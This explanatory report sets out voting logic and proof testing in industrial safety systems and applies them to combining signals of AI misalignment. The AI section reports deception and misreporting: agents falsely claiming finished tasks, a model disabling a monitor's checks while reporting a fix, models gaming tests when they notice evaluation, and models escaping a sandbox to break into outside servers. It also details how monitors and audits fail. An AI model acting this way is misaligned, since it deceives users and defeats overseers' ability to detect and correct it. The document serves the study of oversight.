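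Suppose that three gas detectors each miss a leak 10% of the time and vote to trip in 5% of checks without a leak, and that one check in 1,000 has a leak. If only one detector votes to trip, a trip is justified only if an accident is more than about 5,000 times as bad as a false trip. If two do, the threshold is about 29 times. The best rule is therefore 3oo3 when an accident is less than 29 times as bad as a false trip, 2oo3 when it is between 29 and 5,000 times as bad, and 1oo3 above that.

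The thresholds are far apart because replacing a silence with a vote multiplies the odds of danger by (0.9 / 0.05) × (0.95 / 0.1), or 171. More accurate detectors would widen the middle range further, and the owner would need only a rough idea of the costs to choose correctly. With poor detectors, the range shrinks and the costs matter more.

If a channel is as likely to miss a danger as to vote falsely, and the expected losses q × A and (1 − q) × T are equal, the inequality holds whenever at least half of the channels vote. With three channels, the best rule is then 2oo3. Real shutdown systems rarely have such balanced inputs, and their channels are not independent, so these calculations show only how the best rule changes with losses and error rates. Shared causes make agreement less informative, so a second vote from a similar detector adds less evidence than the factor of 171.

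### Why two out of three became common

Many designers choose 2oo3 by habit, and the cost comparisons support that choice. It is the cheapest three-transmitter rule over a wide range of accident costs, so it is often a reasonable choice when nobody can estimate those costs well. It is also the smallest scheme that tolerates both one dead channel and one false vote. It meets the minimum fault tolerance for SIL 3, and staff can test one channel while the plant runs, which the engineers at Chalk River valued most.

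These reasons apply mainly to sensors, which are fairly cheap and easy to wire into a vote. Ye's example of a complete function has three transmitters voting 2oo3, one logic solver, and two shutdown valves in 1oo2. The valves are 1oo2 because they sit one after the other on the pipe. For a 2oo2 vote, the plant would have to put them on parallel branches, so that gas keeps flowing until both close. A 2oo3 vote among valves would need still more pipework. Designers who use 2oo3 for the sensors and 1oo2 for the valves therefore accept that one valve closing by mistake will stop the flow.

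## What happens when a channel is out of service or silently dead?

Staff sometimes take a transmitter out of service for testing or repair while the plant is running, and a transmitter can also fail without anyone noticing. Either way, the group has fewer working channels than its designers intended, which changes the effective voting rule even though nobody has edited the logic.

### From three channels to two

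Suppose the three transmitters on the gas vessel vote 2oo3 and technicians disconnect one. The logic solver still needs a value for the missing vote. If staff set it to "trip", one more vote shuts the plant down, so the remaining two transmitters work as a 1oo2 pair. If staff set it to "no trip", both must vote to trip, so they work as a 2oo2 pair. The table assumes a beta of 15% and uses the PDS factors.

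| State of the 2oo3 group | Rule for the remaining channels | Missed demands | Rate of false trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three in service | 2oo3 | 1 in 720 | One in 190 years |
| One vote set to "trip" | 1oo2 | 1 in 1,500 | One in 29 years |
| One vote set to "no trip" | 2oo2 | 1 in 120 | One in 380 years |

For a short test, "trip" is usually the better setting. Over 24 hours, the chance that either of the other two transmitters falsely votes to trip is only about one in 10,000. Meneley writes that staff at CANDU reactors put the channel under test into the tripped state. Mistakes during the test are a bigger problem, and he reports that manual testing has caused several spurious trips. The Darlington station instead uses an automatic test system, isolated from the trip logic by optical couplings.

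Setting one vote to "trip" turns MooN into (M−1)oo(N−1), and setting it to "no trip" turns it into Moo(N−1). A 1oo2 pair has no good setting for a test, because "trip" shuts the plant down and "no trip" leaves only one transmitter that can trip it. A 2oo4 group becomes 1oo3 or 2oo3, so it still tolerates a dead channel during a test at either setting.

A transmitter that has silently died counts as a "no trip" vote. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* describes the equivalent for three controllers with relay-like outputs, where a unit that fails open circuit leaves a 1oo2 system and one that fails short circuit leaves a 2oo2 system. With the failure rates in the example, exactly one of the three transmitters is dead for about 90 hours in an average year. During that time the vessel has 2oo2 protection, and nothing in the control room shows it. A misalignment probe that stopped working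 after a model update would be similar, because its lack of alerts would look like a clean result.

### What self-diagnosis adds

Many devices test themselves continuously. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that these tests detect. Lundteigen's *Safety Instrumented Systems* gives typical values of 80–99% for controllers and 70–90% for sensors, but often 0% for shutdown valves. For valves, designers rely on de-energise-to-trip instead.

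Suppose a transmitter has four dangerous failures per million hours and its diagnostics detect three of them. Without diagnostics, all four would stay hidden until the yearly test, giving a PFDavg of 0.0175. With diagnostics and a 24-hour repair, the three detected failures add 0.00007 and the hidden one adds 0.0044. Diagnostics cut missed demands by a factor of about four, provided someone responds to the alarm.

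The designer must also decide what the system does when it detects a fault. Lundteigen's list of fail-safe measures includes automatically switching a 2oo3 group to 1oo2.

Another option is 1oo2D, where D stands for diagnostics. As Part 6 of IEC 61508 describes it, both channels normally have to vote for a trip, as in 2oo2. If diagnostics find a fault in one channel, the system follows the other channel alone. The system trips if both channels have faults, or if they disagree and the diagnostics cannot tell which is wrong. If a demand comes while one transmitter is silently dead, the two disagree and the plant shuts down, so the pair protects about as well as 1oo2. But if a transmitter falsely votes for a trip and the diagnostics detect the fault, the plant keeps running.

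If the diagnostics detected 90% of false votes on the gas vessel, a 1oo2D pair would trip falsely about once in 180 years. That is close to the rate for 2oo3, and the pair uses one fewer transmitter. This assumes that the diagnostics never identify the wrong channel as faulty. If they did, the system would use the faulty transmitter and ignore the good one.

Comparing the two channels is a form of diagnosis. Hokstad (2005), in *Probability of Failure on demand (PFD)*, derived formulas for 1oo2D and noted that comparison may detect a different share of independent failures than of shared ones. If two transmitters are wrong in the same way, comparing them does not reveal the fault.

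Some plants keep running on one channel while they repair the other. Moore Industries, an instrument maker, describes a customer with two radar level transmitters voting 1oo2 who did not want a detected fault to stop the process. The faulty transmitter triggers an alarm and drops out of the vote, and the other protects the process alone until staff finish the repair, normally within 72 hours.

Redundant controllers may also run in "hot standby", where one controller acts and a second takes over if self-tests find a fault in the first. Lundteigen counts this as 1oo1 for safety, because the standby doesn't help if the self-tests miss the fault. The standby mainly keeps the plant running.

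A third controller does not guarantee that the plant will keep running either. Reliabilityweb's *Why a single safety controller failure triggered a gas turbine trip* describes a turbine with three controllers voting 2oo3. One controller failed gradually, which disturbed its synchronisation with the others. The system then shut the turbine down, as it was designed to do for such a fault.

### What a proof test finds and misses

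When tests are further apart, the failures that diagnostics miss have more time to occur and stay hidden. Testing every two years instead of every year doubles a single transmitter's PFDavg. For a 1oo2 or 2oo3 group, the independent term quadruples because it contains τ², while the shared term doubles. On the gas vessel, the 2oo3 group's PFDavg would rise from 0.0014 to 0.0029.

These formulas assume that the test finds every hidden failure. Lundteigen describes a typical test of a pressure transmitter. A technician closes a manual valve to isolate the transmitter from the process, and control-room operators inhibit the trip. The technician then pressurises the transmitter's tubing up to the setpoint, and the operators check that the logic solver registers the right value and responds. In normal operation the transmitter reads the pressure through an opening in the vessel wall. That opening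 is on the other side of the closed valve, so the test cannot show whether dirt has plugged it. If all three transmitters share a plugged opening, all three could pass the test and still be useless.

Hauge and Lundteigen (2008) explain in *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* that no function test fully reproduces a demand, because creating a real fire, gas leak or overpressure would be dangerous. Tests can also introduce faults, for instance when a technician calibrates a device wrongly or forgets to reconnect it.

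Proof-test coverage (PTC) is the share of hidden dangerous failures that a test reveals. If the routine test happens every τ₁ hours and a complete test or overhaul every τ₂ hours, the PFDavg of a single channel is:

PFDavg = PTC × λτ₁/2 + (1 − PTC) × λτ₂/2

Suppose the yearly test finds 90% of a transmitter's hidden failures, and the rest are found only at an overhaul every ten years. The failures that the yearly test finds add 0.0039 to PFDavg and the rest add 0.0044, for a total of 0.0083. This is nearly twice the figure for a perfect yearly test, and the 10% of failures that the yearly test misses cause more than half of the missed demands.

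The same formula shows how an extra, incomplete test can help. Fully closing a shutdown valve stops production, so some plants also do a partial stroke test, in which the valve moves only part of the way. Rausand and Lundteigen (2017), in *Solutions for problems in Reliability of Safety-Critical Systems*, work through an example with three kinds of hidden valve failure:

| Failure | Share of hidden dangerous failures | Share that a partial stroke reveals |
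|---|---|---|
| Valve does not close | 40% | 100% |
| Valve closes too slowly | 40% | 20% |
| Valve leaks when closed | 20% | 0% |

The coverage is therefore 40% + 8%, or 48%. With eight hidden failures per million hours and a full test every year, the valve has a PFDavg of 0.035. Adding monthly partial tests reduces it by 44%, to 0.0196. The coverage estimate depends on judgement. Elsewhere in the same solutions, Rausand and Lundteigen suggest about 90% for the first failure and 50% for the second, which would give 56%.

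### Testing on different days

Staggering the tests of two channels makes independent failures less likely to overlap and shortens the time that a shared fault stays hidden. If technicians test both transmitters on the same day each year, a fault that disables both stays hidden for six months on average. If they test one in January and the other in July, a test happens every six months, and the fault stays hidden for three months on average. In a 1oo2 pair, repairing the first dead transmitter they find is enough to restore protection.

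With a beta of 15%, staggered tests halve the pair's PFDavg, from 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, without any extra tests. With tests four months apart, a fault that disables all three transmitters in a 2oo3 group would stay hidden for an average of two months instead of six, but only if staff check the other two as soon as they find one dead. Separate test days also make it less likely that one technician makes the same calibration error on every channel.

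The main obstacle to staggering tests is cost. Lundteigen notes that it can be more practical to test many transmitters in one campaign. Hauge and Lundteigen add that installations with few or no permanent staff often have to fit their tests around such campaigns. Staggering also doesn't help with shared faults that the test cannot reveal, such as the plugged opening.

### Rules for bypasses

A bypass is any action that disables or overrides a safety function. Staff need bypasses for some tests and start-ups, but operators may also use them to disable a function they no longer trust.

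The effect of a bypass on protection depends on how much of the function it disables. Bypassing one of three transmitters for 72 hours, with its vote set to "no trip", removes about half an hour of the gas vessel's protection on average. Bypassing the whole function for 72 hours removes all 72 hours. The function with 2oo3 transmitters has a risk-reduction factor of 275 and needs 150, so about 27 hours of full bypass a year would use up the margin. The PFDavg formulas do not include bypass time, so a plant can meet its target in the calculation but miss it in operation.

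Hauge and Lundteigen recommend strict control of bypasses, partly because staff can set or remove them wrongly. Their guideline asks for written procedures that cover:

- the conditions under which staff may use a bypass
- how to set it, remove it and verify that it is gone
- how to log its status and tell the next shift about it

They also want plants to let only authorised staff access the safety system's hardware and software, and to decide before operation begins how long repairs may take and which functions nobody may bypass.

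According to Lundteigen, IEC 61508 requires plants to monitor all temporary outages, and operators must keep each outage within its time limit and keep compensating measures working throughout. On the gas vessel, a compensating measure could be an operator who watches a separate pressure gauge and has the authority and means to close the feed valve by hand. Norway's offshore regulations similarly require staff to know which safety barriers are impaired, and require companies to repair them or compensate for the loss.

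The system can also enforce the time limit automatically. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* reproduces a checklist that independent reviewers use to check whether the system shuts the plant down if staff have not fixed a fault within the permitted repair time. If a fault on a safety-critical input does not cause a trip, the reviewers check whether it raises a safety-critical alarm and whether the procedures define what the operator must do.

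### Using field failures to revise the test interval

Designers calculate the first test interval from generic failure rates, which may not reflect how the new equipment performs (Vatn, 2024, *Procedures for updating test intervals based on experience data*). Hauge and Lundteigen's guideline, which SINTEF updated in 2021 and 2023, describes how a plant can correct those rates.

Staff record every hidden dangerous failure and compare the total with the expected number, which is the number of devices times the time in service times the assumed failure rate. The data come from unplanned shutdowns as well as planned tests. The control system logs which valves moved whenever the plant shuts down, so even a false trip can reveal a stuck valve if someone reviews the log.

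The simpler of the two methods only doubles or halves the interval. A plant may consider doubling it if the observed failure rate is less than half the assumed one and the whole 90% confidence interval lies below the assumed rate. It must halve the interval if the observed rate is more than twice the assumed one and the whole confidence interval lies above it.

In one of the guideline's examples, a plant has 800 smoke detectors, each with an assumed rate of 0.8 hidden failures per million hours. At that rate, the plant would expect 11 failures in two years, but it finds only two. The observed rate is 0.14 per million hours, with a confidence interval from 0.025 to 0.45, so the plant may consider testing half as often.

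Results are rarely this clear for smaller groups. Another plant has 35 blowdown valves, which release pressure in an emergency, with an assumed failure rate of 2.9 per million hours. One failure in three years gives an observed rate of 1.1, but the confidence interval runs from 0.056 to 5.2, which includes the assumed rate. The second method therefore combines the two rates. It treats the design estimate as one failure in about 345,000 hours of service and adds the plant's one failure in 920,000 hours, for a combined rate of 1.6 per million hours. That would allow a test interval of about 22 months instead of 12, which the method rounds down to 18. If no valve had failed, the test interval would have gone to 24 months, the most the method allows in one change.

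The three transmitters on the gas vessel would together have only one hidden failure in about 38 years, so the plant could never check the assumed rate from their record alone. Plants have to pool data from similar devices, and the resulting estimate is reliable only if those devices work under similar conditions.

Hauge and Lundteigen warn against changing the test interval based on numbers alone. Staff may have missed or misclassified failures, the equipment may have changed during the period, and extra tests add wear and chances for mistakes. As Lundteigen puts it, more frequent testing compensates for unreliable equipment without making it more reliable. If several transmitters fail because of the same calibration error, or several valves because of sand, Hauge and Lundteigen recommend finding and removing the cause rather than testing more often.

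## Which misalignment signals could vote, and how reliable are they?

Engineers can give a pressure transmitter a vote because they know what it measures and roughly how often it fails. AI developers want to detect misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Developers train a large network on text and then reward the answers they like, rather than writing aims into it directly. A model can earn those rewards while learning something other than what the developer had in mind.

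Small cases of misalignment turn up without anyone planting them. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents everyday errands in simulated apps. One agent had to forward the return label for a cabinet but could not read the attachment. It wrote its own text file under the original filename, sent that, and told the user it had sent the printable label. A developer considering a pause worries more about a model that does such things persistently and when the stakes are higher, for instance by weakening the safety research it is helping with.

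A developer can look for misalignment in five places: the model's behaviour in tests, its internal activity, its written reasoning, incidents during use, and the findings of outside evaluators. To combine these signals in a sensible voting rule, the developer needs to know each one's detection rate (the share of misaligned cases it flags) and false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases it flags).

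### Behavioural tests and audits

In a behavioural test, the developer puts a model in an invented situation and records what it does. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes simulations of imagined deployments where a failure would do harm and runs models through them with its open-source tool Petri. In Petri, a second model plays the user and makes up the replies of any software the tested model calls. An alignment audit is a wider investigation that draws on many such tests.

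The best published result is from Anthropic. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two benign versions. When a user asked one saboteur to repair a crashing safety monitor, it made the monitor's deception checks return empty results and said the problem was fixed. The auditing tool Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and an auditor who did not know which models were saboteurs had two hours to judge them.

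The auditor correctly identified all five models, with three detections out of three and no false alarms on the two benign models. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate reaches down to 29%, and the one for the false-alarm rate reaches up to 84%.

Petri's automatic report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its scores for individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, but averaging over thousands of transcripts hid it, because even the benign versions misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. The auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

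*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, on 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and had been trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model and listed ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best added tool, which used another model to write many varied openings of text for the target to continue.

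In an earlier Anthropic test, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an automated investigator found a planted goal in 13% of runs, and in 42% when the researchers combined many runs. Combining runs helps here because one run often misses what another finds.

AuditBench gives no false-alarm rate, because every model in it has a hidden behavior. The scoring is also lenient, since nine wrong guesses carry no penalty if the tenth is right. A real auditor who reported ten suspicions about every model would have to investigate them all.

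### Probes and other readings of a model's internals

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it works, and estimates whether they match a pattern such as deception. Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compare each agent's reports on its errands with the log of what it had done and mark the deceptive ones. They then ran the transcripts through a separate open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activations.

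The probe had a high AUROC of 0.979, which is the chance that it scores a random deceptive case above a random honest one. But its detection rate was only 18.9% when the alarm threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of turns, and 56.8% when it allowed them on 2%. The agents' runs averaged 16 turns, so if false alarms occur independently on each turn, a 1% rate means at least one false alarm in about 15% of honest runs.

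Rates from different tests are hard to compare because the probe's rates are per turn, the two audits' are per model, and other monitors' are per conversation. A decision to pause applies to a whole model, which may have millions of conversations. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them would raise 10,000 false alarms per million. Before such a monitor could vote, the developer would have to decide how many flags, and of what kind, count as one vote.

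The probe reads transcripts through another model, so it is closer to a second reader than to a sensor inside the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues tested tools that look inside the suspect model, and these did worse than the best tools that only prompt it. On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, with the milder of two kinds of training against confession, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from example conversations, they made almost no difference. One tool, which pushed the activations toward honesty, lowered the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. Some tools found the right clue, but the investigator did not use it.

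### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can read it for signs of bad intent. In Treutlein and colleagues' audit, one saboteur model's reasoning mentioned its hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. It refused an unauthorised request in the same transcript, so checking only its actions would have found nothing wrong.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning have shown modest accuracy in tests. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) tested whether readers could tell from a model's reasoning that its final answer would be unsafe. Human annotators and GPT-4.1 studied 100 examples and then judged 60 new ones, and both did worse than a simple probe on the activations behind the reasoning. One annotator estimated that studying the examples fully would have taken 20 hours. In a larger comparison on three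 sets of harmful requests, a monitor based on the small model GPT-4.1-nano had F1 scores of 51 to 55 out of 100, compared with 24 to 33 for a baseline. F1 combines the share of unsafe cases caught with the share of flags that were right, but it does not give a false-alarm rate. The tests also covered harmful requests, not a model's hidden aims.

### Incidents in use

An incident is something a model did in actual use. It is harder to dismiss than a test result, but it provides a signal only after the model has acted, and it needs interpretation because honest failures and software faults can look like deceit. Zhang and colleagues' rule for simulated errands is one way to separate them. A failed task counts as deception only if the agent's report contradicts, hides or plays down something it had already seen, according to the log. In one errand, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of mailbox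 queries, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

Nobody can directly measure the detection rate for incidents, because that would require counting the misaligned acts that no one noticed. Developers can instead test their monitors by replaying known cases. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, OpenAI described in October 2026 how it tests its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including some in which agents tried to disable the monitoring.

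### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator has less reason than the developer to want a test to find no misalignment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The tasks included generating training data and choosing monitors for another model, and each gave the tested model chances to do the work badly on purpose.

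An AI grader flagged some runs as sabotage. The evaluators checked a subset by hand, and all of those were false alarms. They confirmed no sabotage in any of the four models, so their test gives no detection rate. They add that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it would not be caught, or might wait for some other trigger.

The outside evaluators were also not fully independent of the developer. They could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5. They built their test on Anthropic's Petri and used an Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to run every scenario, including those that tested Sonnet 4.5. If Petri's scenarios had a blind spot, the developer's audit and the outside audit could both miss the same problem.

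Developers also test one another's models. Anthropic explains that these tests look for the most concerning actions a model might attempt when given the opportunity, and do not estimate how often that opportunity would arise. A positive finding therefore shows that the behaviour is possible, but is little evidence of how often it occurs.

### Planted misalignment as a proof test

Both audits that reported detection rates used models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, because measuring a detection rate requires known cases of misalignment. Souly and colleagues had no such cases, and found their grader hard to tune as a result. Planting a hidden behaviour in a model and checking whether auditors find it is equivalent to a proof test in a safety-instrumented system.

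The usual proof test of a transmitter cannot reveal a plugged opening in the vessel wall, and tests that use planted misalignment have a similar gap. In AuditBench, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% for models that learned from example conversations. The detection rate therefore depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour, and nobody knows which method, if either, produces behaviour like misalignment that arises by accident.

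Treutlein and colleagues trained their saboteurs to do damage but not to hide it. They list three harder cases for future work:

- models that underperform so subtly that no single action is strong evidence
- models that conceal their aims
- models that notice an audit and behave well until it ends

Their saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch.

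Estimating proof-test coverage requires a list of the ways a device can fail. No agreed list exists for misalignment, so the coverage of misalignment tests is unknown. The AgentDecept errands avoid part of the problem because nobody trained those agents to deceive. But an AI judge supplied the labels, and most of the deceptions were false claims of finished work, which are very different from pursuing a hidden long-term aim.

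### Monitors that fail together

Some developers run a guard model, a classifier that reads conversations and flags unsafe ones. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, measured how well guards detect out-of-distribution failures, meaning kinds of misbehaviour absent from their training. They trained guards on a restricted set of safe and unsafe conversations, then tested them on seven new kinds of failure, including scheming, extreme flattery, insecure code and lying about software calls. They set each monitor's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

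One alternative used five guards and took the highest of their five scores, which is a 1oo5 vote with a recalibrated threshold. Others added detectors that test whether a conversation looks unlike the training data. The perplexity detector measures how surprising the words are to a language model trained on safe conversations, and the Mahalanobis detector measures how far the activations lie from those of safe conversations.

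| Monitor | Average detection on seven new failures | Detection of scheming | Detection of hidden tool use | False alarms on safe Swahili conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guard | 38.8% | 37.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Five guards | 37.1% | 28.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 43.1% | 45.7% | 0.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 47.7% | 8.5% | 98.4% |
| Guard and both detectors | 45.7% | 51.4% | 2.2% | 97.8% |

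The single guard caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of a familiar kind. On the new kinds, five guards did slightly worse than one because their outputs were highly correlated, just as identical transmitters add little protection against a shared cause of failure. Adding detectors of a different kind helped by four to seven percentage points, but no combination reached 20% on three of the seven failures.

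The extra detection brought false alarms on harmless but unusual conversations. The guard with the Mahalanobis detector flagged nearly every safe conversation in Swahili, a language missing from its training data. Adding 20 Swahili examples cut these false alarms to 7.6% without lowering average detection. The 1% false-alarm rate therefore applies only to conversations similar to those in the monitor's training data.

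Using models from different companies is the AI equivalent of buying transmitters from different makers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much that helps. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that each had labels from 100 people. Kohli measured how strongly the judges' errors correlated and converted the average correlation ρ (rho) into an equivalent number of independent judges:

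Effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

A panel of nine judges with a correlation of ρ = 0.39 was worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges can't raise that above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The beta-factor model similarly limits the benefit of adding redundant transmitters. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items. Independent judges would be expected to do so on fewer than one.

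Other panels give similar figures. The correlation in the last row follows from the reported number of effective judges.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine judges from seven families, Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 judges that label products for online shops, *SynthAVE* (2026) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Ten open-weight judges, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | 0.21 | 3.5 |

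Choosing judges from different model families only partly reduces their shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. The problem may get worse as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong.

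The pattern appears in other tasks too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, while those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

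Eckhardt and Lee's model of shared difficulty may explain part of this, but Kohli found that difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. However, Kohli measured an item's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it, and the items that confuse people may not be the ones that confuse models.

None of these panels judged misalignment, but they matter because most of the candidate channels use AI judges. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled the data for the AgentDecept probes, casting all three votes on each transcript. Sonnet 4.5 ran the British scenarios, and AI graders scored the sabotage audit's transcripts. A developer could count a behavioural test, a probe and an outside evaluation as three signals even though all three relied on similar models to recognise bad behaviour.

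Detectors built in different ways can come much closer to independence. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, tested three image classifiers on 2,000 real photographs. On 33 of them, at least two classifiers wrongly reported that the photograph was AI-generated, less than twice the roughly 19 that their separate false-alarm rates predict under independence. This result concerns fake images, and nobody has published the same measurement for a set of misalignment signals.

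### Shared weaknesses in making models safe

Similar questions arise about the methods meant to prevent misalignment. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) used argument to judge which of seven conditions would cause each of seven alignment methods to fail.

Of the seven alignment methods, training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and training a strong model under a weaker one are the cheapest to adopt, and they share almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven could fail if a model generalises dangerously from its alignment training, and at least four could fail if a model learns early to pretend that it shares its developer's aims.

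Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, which they consider promising additions because these work differently from the methods in the table. Pretence is still a plausible shared cause of failure, because a model that pretends to be aligned during training could also do so during a behavioural test or an outside evaluation.

### When a model recognises a test

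A model that recognises a test can behave differently during it, even without a long-term plan. Test awareness could weaken behavioural tests, audits and outside evaluations at once, because all of them put the model in an artificial situation. It could also weaken probes and readers of written reasoning when developers apply them to test transcripts, because those transcripts may contain no bad behaviour or intent. Monitoring of real use is less exposed to this problem, although a model may suspect that it is being monitored there too.

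Models can notice that they are being tested. In the British tests, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases when it answered without reasoning and 36.3% when it reasoned first. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1% of cases. These figures are lower bounds, since a model may notice a test without mentioning it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, according to *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarises a report by The Decoder.

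Whether a model notices a test matters to a vote only if noticing changes its behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger gave Petri real system prompts, tools and code in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (March 2026). Audit transcripts became much harder to distinguish from real use, and their realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly.

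In the November 2026 post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This line cut the share of runs in which the model cheated from 34% to 7%. It barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. If runs are independent, ten runs would catch Fable 5.2 cheating at least once 98% of the time without the line and 52% with it. The work took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

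Reviewers can also mistake a real problem for a false alarm, the opposite error from that of the British evaluators, whose flagged runs all proved harmless. When a grader flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions, peralice at first suspected a fault in the grader, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

*AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* (Fadelli) describes an experiment in which researchers in India gave ten older models everyday dilemmas and a rule that required them to set aside a value such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers, by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers worded the rule differently for each value, so they could not fully separate the effect of the value from the effect of the wording.

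More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, and Souly and colleagues made some progress. When they ran ordinary coding tasks through their simulation, models could hardly tell the transcripts from real use, and the best model picked out the simulated transcript only 62% of the time. The scenarios with opportunities for sabotage still looked more like tests than real use did. The evaluators think this may be partly unavoidable, because models rarely do such high-stakes work in real deployments and the task itself can therefore suggest a test.

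## What has made AI developers pause so far, and how many signals did it take?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their AI work several times, usually because of one kind of evidence. In most cases, that evidence was an incident in which an agent did something outside its task during training or testing. Neither company describes waiting for a second, independent method to confirm the problem. Their accounts also include earlier warnings that they overlooked or dismissed, which are the equivalent of missed trips in a safety-instrumented system.

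### What the written policies require

The large developers publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit it to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but Anthropic withdrew this commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The policy had always allowed revisions, and it warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

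Even the old pledge was triggered by a capability rather than by signs of misalignment, so it was closer to a limit on how much gas a vessel may hold than to a pressure trip. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also relies on capability thresholds, such as a "Critical" level for cyberattack skills. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came closer to testing for misalignment. They included thresholds for whether a model could understand its situation and evade oversight well enough to undermine human control, and proposed automatic monitoring of its written reasoning in response. But these thresholds still measure capability, and a model could cross one without having any unwanted aims.

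OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the closest thing to a voting rule, an operating procedure the company introduced after an incident in July. Classifiers read the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

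One alert that nobody can refute is therefore enough, and doubt counts as a vote to trip. The monitoring that produces the alert is less sensitive because the investigators see only the cases that the classifiers pass on. Both stages have to flag the behaviour, as in a 2oo2 vote.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July incident began in OpenAI's tests of its models' hacking ability. OpenAI ran the models without the safeguards it applies to released products, in sandboxes, which are isolated computers that are supposed to have no route to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped this isolation, shared what they had learned on an improvised message board, and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI describes this as reward hacking, in which a model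 earns a reward in a way its trainers did not intend, and counts it as a form of misalignment.

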